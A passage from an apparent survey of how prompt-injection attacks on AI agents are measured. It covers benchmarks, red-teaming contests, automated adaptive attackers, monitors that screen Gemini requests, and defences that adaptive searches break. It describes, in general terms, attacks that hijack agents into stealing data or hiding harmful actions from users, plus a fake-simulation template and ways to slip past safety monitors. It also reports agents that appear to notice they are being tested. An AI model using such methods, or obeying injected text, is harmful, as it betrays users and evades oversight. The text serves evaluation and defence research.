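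They chose this design because a failed attack could mean either that the agent resisted or that the tool was too weak to find the flaw. A company that runs one tool and gets a clean report can't tell which. If a second tool breaks the same scenario under the same limits, the company knows that the first tool missed something.

A result of "no violation found" therefore applies only to one tool, one goal and one set of conditions. Promptfoo's ten messages to Letta Code all failed, but another tool, a better attack model or a skilled person might have succeeded in ten messages. The agent may also break rules that no scenario covers.

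A comparison of tools is only informative if some attacker can break the scenarios. If an agent can't carry out the attack goal, every tool will score zero. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a test for this from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. The evaluator gives the agent the attack goal as an ordinary user request, with no other task. If the agent fails this test, its failure to carry out the goal under attack is poor evidence that it resisted.

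### Task completion under attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses four environments built specially for testing, which imitate an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each is a collection of data objects, such as an inbox or a calendar, that the agent reads and changes through tools. The researchers wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attack goals, then paired each task with every goal in its environment. The office suite's 40 tasks and six goals make 240 pairs, and the four environments together have 629. A later version has more than 900.

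AgentDojo's state checks are fixed functions that examine the environment after a run, sometimes comparing it with a copy made beforehand. AgentDojo avoids language-model judges because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. A second set of checks determines whether the agent did what the user asked, and together the two sets give three measures.

| Measure | What it counts |
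| --- | --- |
| Benign utility | Share of user tasks completed when there is no attack |
| Utility under attack | Share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects |
| Targeted attack success rate | Share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met |

An agent that never does anything has an attack success rate of 0%, so the rate needs to be reported with a measure of usefulness. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports an example from AgentDojo in which GPT-4o, under attack, completed 61% of tasks with no defence, 32% with a detector that looks for injected instructions, and 70% when the user's request was repeated to the model. The attack success rate alone wouldn't show that the detector roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

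The same paper describes a flaw in how AgentDojo measures utility under attack. In some cases, the attack text replaces information the task needs. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, but the attack overwrites the bill. The agent then can't pay it even if it resists the attack, so the measured utility is too low.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed more often against more capable models, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. Even GPT-4o never achieved one of the attacker's travel goals, which was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It often did one of the two, but an all-or-nothing check records such a run as a failed attack, even though the user may have lost money or privacy.

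Success rates also varied greatly by environment. In the Slack environment, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases, possibly because the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. An overall average therefore depends heavily on how many cases come from each environment.

AgentDojo's original attacks no longer separate leading models. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that they succeed no more than 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's own newer attacks, which target the files agents use for instructions, memory and skills, succeeded 65% of the time against OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The low AgentDojo rates don't show that current agents resist prompt injection in general. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, and its environments and checks can still be used with newer ones.

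### Attacks added to professional work

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, is realistic mainly because of the tasks users give the agent. The company started with GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work assignments, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in the real world. In one kind of task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attack goals include stealing data and installing ransomware, and PromptArmor uses fixed checks to determine whether each attack succeeded.

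The success rates range from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. GPT-6 Astra is at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. All 22 models ran at medium effort, a setting that limits how much they reason.

The leaderboard is labeled "k=5", which could mean that each attack had up to five attempts or that each score averages five runs. Every rate is a whole number of successes out of 210, such as 5 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 192 for Grok 4.5, and 210 is 42 times five. But PromptArmor can't have used 42 scenarios and counted each one as broken when any of five attempts worked, because every rate would then be a multiple of 1/42, and Gemini 4 Argon's 4.3% (nine out of 210) is not.

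That leaves two plausible readings. PromptArmor may have run 42 scenarios five times each, which would make the published figures single-attempt rates, or it may have used 210 scenarios and allowed five attempts at each. The first seems likelier because 42 times five is 210, but we can't confirm it from the percentages alone. The difference is large, since a 10% success rate on single attempts could become as much as 41% within five independent attempts.

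The published 95% confidence intervals do not appear to account for repeated runs of the same scenario. Models with the same rate have the same interval, and the widths are close to what the textbook formula gives for about 190 independent trials. If there were 42 scenarios and the five runs of each always gave the same result, the margin around Claude Fable 5.2's 10.0% would be about nine percentage points, not the published 4.2. In that extreme case, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would come from a single scenario. The order of the top few models is therefore uncertain, but Grok 4.5 would remain clearly separated from them under any reasonable interval.

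PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits if customers believe that current models are easy to attack. It also promotes the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. A fixed check limits the company's influence on how each run is scored, but not on which tasks and attacks are included. If the company favoured attacks that worked, its success rates apply to strong attacks rather than typical ones.

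### How state checks fail

*REDAgentBench* (Zixing Chen, Xingyuan Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,661 attack cases in five sandboxed settings, including email and banking. In tests of six models in three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), attacks succeeded in 65.7% of cases on average. Judges that read only the transcript, the record of what the agent said and did, gave attack success rates 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower than state checks did.

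*LITMUS* also found cases in which the agent refused in words although the dangerous operation had already been completed. Its verdicts on the system's state depend partly on a model's judgment, though, because GPT-4o chooses the inspection commands and interprets their output.

The evaluator writes a state check before the attack, so it covers the places where the evaluator expected harm and can miss harm elsewhere. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) changed the route to the same harm in existing scenarios. For instance, a check for a stolen file at one location finds nothing if the agent saves the file under another name. On four tasks with a harmful aim but no specified target, the original checks caught one harm, while a language model that could inspect the environment caught all four.

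Setia and colleagues then compared two judges based on the same language model. One could inspect only the final state, and the other could read only the transcript. The table shows how the judges did on 127 harms in three test environments.

| | State judge caught it | State judge missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript judge caught it | 66 | 10 |
| Transcript judge missed it | 33 | 18 |

Many of the 33 harms that only the state judge caught involved a changed route that looked harmless in the transcript. Setia and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that sends a slide deck to an internal mailing list, as requested. The transcript looks routine, but the list includes an address outside the company, which a judge can discover only by looking up the list's members.

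In eight of the ten cases that only the transcript judge caught, the harm was complying with an instruction, and the agent did not change the environment. The 18 harms that both judges missed include two that a better-timed check could have caught. In one, a keylogger had not yet taken effect when the state judge checked. In the other, the agent had deleted files, and the state judge had no earlier copy to show that they had existed.

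Counting a harm when either judge reports one catches 86% of the 127 harms, compared with 78% for the state judge alone and 60% for the transcript judge alone. It also raises more false alarms, with 15 on 86 harmless runs, compared with 14 for the state judge and six for the transcript judge. That is a false positive rate of 17%, so a true success rate of 1% would be measured as about 18%.

Combining two separate verdicts worked better than giving one judge both sources. In the environment with the harmless runs, the combination caught 77% of harms, compared with 69% for the single judge. The single judge made about half as many tool calls as the state judge, apparently because the transcript made further inspection seem unnecessary.

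Setia and colleagues suggest running the state judge once over a set of scenarios to find routes that the fixed checks miss, then writing new fixed checks for those routes. This suits a judge that finds many harms but also raises false alarms, because a person can review its findings before changing the test. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2026) also combines fixed rules with a language-model judge, to detect both obvious and subtle unsafe behaviour.

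An attack that never reaches the system can look like one the system resisted, so Zhou and colleagues record execution failures separately. *LITMUS* excludes runs with unclear outcomes from its attack success rate. This avoids counting them as resistance, but the rate can still be misleading if the excluded runs differ from the rest.

Figures from REDAgentBench show how much the treatment of missing runs can affect the results. For Qwen-plus, the table gives the number of harmful runs and the published rate in each harness. The last column divides that number by all 1,661 cases.

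| Harness | Harmful runs | Published rate | Share of all 1,661 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes | 1,162 | 69.9% | 70.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,001 | 66.6% | 60.3% |
| Codex | 1,014 | 61.1% | 61.0% |

OpenClaw's published attack success rate fits a total of about 1,503 runs, so the researchers probably excluded about 158. Counting all of those as failed attacks would put its rate slightly below Codex's, while counting them all as successful would raise it to 69.8%, about the same as Hermes's. Publishing both figures would show that the order of the three harnesses is uncertain.

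An agent may also follow the attacker's instructions but lack the skill to finish. *MobileProbe* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, uses a language model to check transcripts for such runs. These runs cause no harm, so they shouldn't count as successes in an estimate of current damage. But they do show that the agent obeyed the attacker, and a more capable model with the same weakness might complete the task. Reporting them as a separate category makes it possible to measure both current damage and how often agents obey attackers.

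Finally, a check can count an action as a successful attack even though the user authorised it or the agent took it unprompted. If a shop's agent issues a refund, the check must establish whether the user asked for one. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their refund scenario by giving the agent a task that doesn't authorise refunds.

Leaks that the attack didn't cause are harder to rule out. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested how three agents handled data in ordinary work (Singapore AISI, 2026). Agents that completed their tasks often also looked at information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. In an attack scenario, a state check would record such a leak as a successful attack. Evaluators can detect these leaks by running the same task with harmless text in place of the payload. If the agent leaks data in 4% of those runs and in 10% of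 the runs with the attack, the attack accounts for about six of the ten percentage points.

### Realism against repeatability

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by keeping more of the original software, but they have to install, reset and inspect every component they keep. The benchmarks in this section differ in how much of that software they keep.

| Benchmark | Where the agent works | Size | What it mainly compares |
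| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | Four environments built for testing | 629 pairs, from 27 attack goals | Models and defences |
| REDAgentBench | Five sandboxed settings | 1,661 cases | Models and harnesses |
| LITMUS | A live Ubuntu system | 819 cases, from 117 base requests | Models |
| FrontierBreach | GDPval tasks with added attacks | Probably 210 results per model | Models |
| GreyZone | Ten existing applications, with some outside services simulated | 46 scenarios | Attacking tools |

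Even simulated services take a lot of work to build. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Zhaorun Chen, Xun Liu and colleagues, 2026), the source of some of the scenarios that Setia and colleagues modified, has more than 50 environments that imitate real services. It includes over 6,000 scenarios, some of which are ordinary tasks without attacks. Seventeen experts spent about 16,000 hours on it over 20 months, or between two and three hours per scenario, and model use cost about $120,000.

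GreyZone is much smaller, so the success rates it produces are less precise. If a tool broke 12 of the 46 scenarios, its success rate would be 26%, with a Wilson interval of 16% to 40% even if all the scenarios were independent. Two tools would need very different results for anyone to rank them confidently.

GreyZone can find weaknesses that nobody designed into the test. The Clawith leak depended on a messaging link between two agents with different permissions. An evaluator building a simplified workplace from scratch might have left out that link, and the attack would then have failed for a reason that doesn't apply to the real software.

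Realism may also affect how the agent behaves. In the Singaporean and Korean tests, some agents showed signs of detecting that they were in a simulation. An agent that detects a test might act more carefully than it would with a real customer, or less carefully because nobody can be hurt. Using existing software removes some clues, but invented customers and empty mailboxes may still reveal the test.

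Zhou and colleagues have released GreyZone in full, so it is easy to repeat but can age in the same way as public prompt sets. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) release the code for *AgentRedBench*, a benchmark of agents connected to imitation business services, but keep the main scenarios private and run evaluations on request. Outsiders can still use the code to build their own tests.

Evaluators can use more than one environment. Purpose-built environments suit tests that need many repeated runs, such as comparing two versions of a model. Evaluators can then try the most successful attacks in a working application. If an attack fails there, the application's logs may show which control stopped it, and evaluators can target that control in the next test.

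## Public competitions with human attackers

A public competition replaces the attacking tool with hundreds or thousands of people competing for prizes. The organisers learn which agents these people can break, and they keep the attacks. A meaningful success rate is harder to calculate because participants choose what to attack and when to stop.

### How a contest works

The organisers first write the scenarios. Gray Swan, which ran both contests described below, gives each scenario an agent, a set of mostly simulated tools, an attack goal and success criteria. A participant picks a scenario and a target on the website, writes a payload and reads the agent's response. The participant can then revise the payload and try again, so the attackers are adaptive.

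Participants don't know which model they are attacking. Otherwise they might concentrate on a famous one or start with tricks already known to work on it. In 2025 each model was named after a star, such as Polaris. For the later contest Gray Swan shuffled the names separately for each participant, so participants couldn't usefully tell each other which name was an easy target.

Prizes affect which kinds of attack people submit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in AgentDojo's environments that paid $200 for the shortest successful payload in each challenge. Rivals could take the prize by finding a shorter one, so the collected attacks are probably shorter than people would otherwise write. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. For the paper's automated attacks, the agent had to complete only the attacker's task, so the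 human and automated success rates measure different things.

Software evaluates most submissions because there are too many for people to read. In the 2025 challenge, participants could appeal to human experts. Appeals mostly correct wrongful rejections, because participants have no reason to challenge a failed attack that was counted as a success.

### The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan challenge

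The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sponsored a month-long challenge in March and April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The challenge included 22 models and 44 scenarios, which Gray Swan released in four weekly waves, and prizes totaled $171,800. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that could look up 100 patients, and the attacker posed as one patient to try to get another's records.

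Gray Swan (2025) calculated each model's rate by dividing successes by attempts.

| Model | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98,403 | 1,819 | 1.85% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92,425 | 2,259 | 2.44% |
| o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
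| o1 | 80,895 | 2,073 | 2.56% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% |
| Command R | 103,121 | 3,833 | 3.72% |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63,831 | 3,029 | 4.75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Pixtral Large | 65,599 | 4,084 | 6.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

The other seven models, which remained anonymous at their developers' request, had rates between 2.99% and 4.64%.

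Despite these low rates, participants broke every model in every scenario. Each of the 968 combinations of model and scenario received about 1,860 attempts on average. The top five participants all finished with 924 different breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, these five had probably broken every combination that counted.

Zou and colleagues also report average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Gray Swan's totals give an overall rate of 3.5%, which is lower than both, so the averages can't be percentages of all attempts. The researchers may have weighted every scenario equally, or left out attempts that participants never submitted for judging. Indirect attacks seem to have been much more effective, but these averages aren't comparable with the figures in the table.

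### The indirect prompt injection competition

Gray Swan's later contest covered only indirect prompt injection, and in most scenarios the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. The contest had 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. The rates for individual models cover 37 scenarios, because the other four belonged to a pilot round. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped design the analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

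In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary. A program checks whether the agent made the harmful tool call. A language model then reads the visible reply and scores how well it conceals what happened. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks.

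The attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rates for the other eight models fell between 0.5% and 8.5%. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

The concealment rule lowers these rates considerably because it excludes attempts in which the agent does harm, such as deleting a user's files, but admits it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those attempts also passed the check on the reply. For Opus 4.5, only about a quarter passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Counting harmful actions alone would shrink the gap between the two models from 17-fold to about eightfold.

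The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated over attempts or submissions. Participants read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, and they submitted only 67,634. Successes make up 12.8% of submissions, four times their share of attempts.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts in scenarios with ordinary tools, 3.1% when the agent operated a graphical interface, and 2.5% in coding scenarios. Gray Swan built the coding scenarios from real transcripts and software repositories, while language models simulated some of the tools in the other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that this realism lowered the coding rate, although participants also divided their effort unevenly across scenarios. If they are right, simpler simulations may overstate how easily attacks work on real coding agents.

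The published 95% interval for the tool scenarios, 4.68% to 4.96%, is probably too narrow. It seems to treat all attempts as independent, but the 50 most active participants account for about 88% of the contest's activity.

### Why the rate belongs to the contest

When only the first success against a given model in a given scenario earns credit, participants move on after succeeding, so most attempts go to hard scenarios. If attacks on a model succeed 10% of the time in one scenario and 1% in another, a participant who keeps trying until they succeed in both needs about 10 attempts for the first and 100 for the second. That is two successes in 110 attempts, or 1.8%, whereas equal effort on both would give 5.5%. Effort in the 2025 challenge followed this pattern across models. The three most robust models drew between 98,000 and 119,000 attempts each, and the three weakest drew between 57,000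 and 76,000.

The attackers' skill also affects the measured success rate. If 100 beginners succeed in 1% of attempts and ten experts succeed in 10%, and each person makes 50 attempts, the overall rate is 1.8%. If a bigger prize attracts ten more experts, the rate rises to 2.5% even though the model is the same.

Participants also reuse attacks that have worked before. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, when participants already had attacks that had succeeded against other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. In the later contest, successes against several models started to accumulate faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective method and applied it repeatedly. Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one character changed counted as new. For a later one-week contest, Anthropic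 and Gray Swan allowed each person at most one successful submission per scenario and model, which limits how much one effective template can add to the count.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. Few real attackers know that much. But the rates are averages that include beginners' failures, so a skilled attacker with the same access could exceed them. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off separate filters, so the contest tested models rather than finished products.

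Contest results also don't show how often agents are attacked in ordinary use, because every contest attempt is an attack, while most emails that an assistant reads are harmless. To estimate how often a user would suffer a successful attack, we would also need to know how many hostile messages reach the agent and how well crafted they are.

### What red-teamers are told to look for

Organisers' instructions also influence the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and attack methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. Some instructions simply asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others ran to more than 500 words. The researchers found 13 ways the exercises differed, including the length of the instructions, the examples they gave and the incentives offered.

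To measure the effect, the researchers took instructions from five real red-team exercises for people, including one from Gray Swan and one from the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three types of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only that category, and the most detailed named a particular poison. GLM-4.7-Flash then wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions, and the researchers tried every attack on five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

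| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% at the lowest level, 16.1% at the middle, 17.3% at the highest |
| Length | 18.0% for short, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |

The researchers controlled the level of detail directly, so its effect is the easiest to interpret. That effect was small and depended on the type of harm. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, perhaps because naming a poison triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%.

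The effect of examples is larger but less certain. Judging by the averages, only two of the five original documents contained examples, so the comparison is between two documents and three others. The two groups also differ in other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which thousands of attacks per document don't remove. They found the same patterns when a stronger, unnamed model wrote the attacks, but it worked from the same five documents.

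No people took part in these simulations, and human contestants might respond differently. A contest's instructions also list the attack goals. A participant who finds a way to cause some other harm normally gets no credit for it, so the results provide little information about harms that the organisers didn't think of.

### Turning winning attacks into a benchmark

After a contest, the organisers can replay the successful attacks on models that no contestant attacked. To build the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, the source of the Opus 4.5 figures at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, Gray Swan filtered the successful attacks from 2025 with a stricter judge. It then took up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so nearly every combination had at least five that passed the stricter judge.

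Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine attacks per combination from the later contest, 2,679 in all. Of these, 344 were attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 were on Opus 4.5, so the set consists mostly of attacks that worked against weaker models.

Gray Swan's current benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to press accounts and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5. The card cites the paper by Dziemian and colleagues, but the attacks come from a separate contest in early 2026. According to the Claude Opus 5 card, the benchmark builds on the published competition with new scenarios. Its makers removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on many of the models. Anthropic adopted the benchmark because Claude models had nearly perfect scores on the older one.

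A larger collection of attacks doesn't necessarily cover more scenarios. LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack an email assistant, produced 208,095 different attacks, but *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) lists only four scenarios for it.

As with Lakera's b3, choosing attacks that beat particular models favours models that weren't in the contest. Anthropic therefore warns that the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were in the 2026 contest, aren't directly comparable with those for the other models.

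The replay of the 2,679 attacks shows roughly how large this effect is. Dziemian and colleagues ran every attack on every model it suited, including the one it had originally beaten. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5%, or about 67 attacks. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked again, and these repeat successes make up about a third of its failures or more. Without them, its failure rate would be 1.7% or lower.

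The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the contest, and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks included 344 that had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro in the contest, but its rate would be at least 37% without them. The newer model resists these attacks better, although nobody had yet tried to adapt them to it.

Keeping only attacks that transfer widely removes those that exploit a weakness peculiar to one model, so a model with unusual weaknesses will look safer than it is. Sponsors may also gain an advantage, because Gray Swan gives developers attack data from the contests, which they could use to train their next models.

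The clearest case of selection is the set of 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released. They chose attacks that had succeeded against a Qwen model but failed against every closed model, so the closed models in the contest should score close to zero on this set. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a language model for cybersecurity, uses 89 of these attacks and warns that they aren't a representative sample. In one comparison, even a small, newer Qwen model requested the attacker's chosen action on only nine of them.

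### Breaks, transfer and invention

A contest provides stronger evidence when it finds a break than when it doesn't. One confirmed success proves that an attack is possible under the contest's conditions, however many other attempts failed. The attack may not be reliable, since many winning attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 scenarios, but the roughly 12,000 attempts against it average only about 320 per scenario. By the rule of three, 320 independent failures would still be compatible with a success rate of nearly 1%.

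Contests also produce enough attacks on different models to study transfer, meaning whether an attack that works on one model also works on others. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the 276 attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues found the same tendency in 2025, and also found that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses.

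Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Scenario difficulty is a simpler explanation for at least part of how well these attacks transfer. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only about a third of the scenarios, and these were probably easier than average, so attacks from them would transfer well to any model. Comparing attacks only within scenarios where both models were successfully attacked would separate attack strength from scenario difficulty.

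Finally, contests record the attacks that people invent. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, and emotional appeals had the lowest, at 1.6%. Skilled participants may have favoured different strategies from beginners, so these differences may partly reflect who used each strategy.

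One participant wrote an attack template that told the agent it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With small wording changes, the template produced 63 successful attacks in the benchmark, across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine of the 13 models.

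## Automated attackers that adapt

Contest participants read an agent's response and rewrite their attack. Software can do this thousands of times without prize money. *The Attacker Moves Second* divides the process into four repeating steps. The attacker proposes one or more payloads, scores their effect on the target, selects the most promising, and updates its approach for the next round.

Suppose the rules of the invented shop test let an attacking program watch the agent. The program posts a hostile review, and the agent only summarises it. The program rewrites the review, and the agent drafts an email to the seller but doesn't send it. The state check records both attacks as failures. A score that gives partial credit for the draft would show that the second version came closer, so the program could build on it.

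Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker "iterative-adaptive" if it learns from repeated attempts on the target, and "defense-adaptive" if it knows how the defence works. Tests of a defence called MELON suggest how much knowing the defence can raise an attacker's success rate. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injected instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that an automated search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing about the defence, and in 95% when it had a full description.

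### Prompted, searching and trained attackers

The simplest automated attacker is an ordinary language model given written instructions, an attack goal and a record of its earlier attempts. Promptfoo worked this way in the two GreyZone runs. The model's parameters never change, so what it learns from one target doesn't carry over to the next.

Search methods also use a language model, but a separate program selects which attempts to pursue. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) branches each attack into several rewrites and drops those that a judge scores poorly. Genetic methods keep a pool of attacks and repeatedly modify the best ones. The genetic search in *The Attacker Moves Second* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write eight new versions per round, and another model scored each from 1 to 10. These scores let the search build on near misses, which a success-or-failure verdict would not have identified.

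Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, by making outputs that earned a reward more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of payloads for one goal. Each payload earns 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training program then calculates an "advantage" for each payload:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes payloads with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight payloads succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and the others each have an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

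*PISmith* (2026) reports that an attacker trained with standard GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, made almost no progress against a model hardened against prompt injection, and that its outputs became so uniform that it stopped exploring. The paper's own attacker, also called PISmith, is trained with a modified method to keep its wording varied.

A search may need hundreds of queries for every new task, whereas a trained attacker can write payloads for many tasks with little additional compute. Comparing the two by queries alone leaves out training, which takes up most of the trained attacker's compute.

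Attackers that adapt don't always succeed more often than attackers that just try again. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested monitors that screen requests to Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They gave a prompted attacker ten turns at each of 100 harmful requests and repeated this 20 times per request. After each turn, the attacker learned whether it had got past the monitor and whether Gemini had given a harmful answer. For any number of turns, it still succeeded less often than it would have by repeating its first turn independently that many times.

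Kramár and colleagues estimated the result of repeating an attack with the repeated-attempts formula, which tends to underestimate it, so the real advantage of repeating was probably larger. Better instructions raised the attacker's single-turn success rate from 20% to 26% but didn't change the conclusion. To credit an attacker's success to adaptation, evaluators therefore need to compare it with plain repetition under the same attempt limit.

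### When a rewrite removes the harm

An attacker that rewrites a request can make it harmless by accident. Suppose the attacker turns a request for working attack code into a request for a story about a hacker. The monitor lets the request through, and the model writes a scene with no usable code. If an attack only had to get past the monitor to succeed, this would count as a success.

Kramár and colleagues therefore compare the target's answer to the rewritten request with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request. The attack succeeds only if it gets past the monitor and a language-model judge finds the target's answer at least as harmful as the unrestricted model's. A rewrite that has lost the harmful purpose should fail this test. The same comparison could help settle whether Golchin and Wetter's reworded prompts kept their original harm.

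The result still depends on the judge and on how capable the unrestricted model is. If that model answers the original request badly, the standard is too low. If it answers very well, an attack that gets substantial help, but less than that model gave, counts as a failure.

Automated attackers also find scoring faults unrelated to harm. Kramár and colleagues looked for better jailbreaks using AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly revises programs or prompts to improve a score. Some early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring program counted the missing replies as successes. The researchers fixed this by counting missing replies as failures.

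In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacker tasked with making the target output a chosen phrase got high scores just by repeating a string many times. This exploited language models' tendency to copy repeated text and showed little about the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none relied on flaws in the scoring.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

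In January 2025, CAISI showed that attacks designed for a specific target can succeed far more often than fixed attacks. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's environments. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the user tasks in the office environment and tested them on the remaining tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

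People adapted the attacks here, but the test design also suits automated attackers. The team tested the attacks on tasks it hadn't used to develop them, so the 81% success rate can't come from tailoring each attack to a particular task. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

CAISI also looked at five attack goals separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and only 80% within 25 attempts, so some goals must have been much harder than others. The average doesn't show these differences, and it weights the harmless email and the ransom demand equally.

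*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but a genetic search raised it to 96%.

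The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with several defences around it. The attacks used 80 cases from AgentDojo, and the search could use up to 800 queries per case. The last column covers only the cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack | Genetic search | Median queries to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
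| Spotlighting (marks off untrusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching barely slowed the search. PIGuard did best against it, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The results for GPT-5 Mini show more clearly that fixed attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence, yet the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases.

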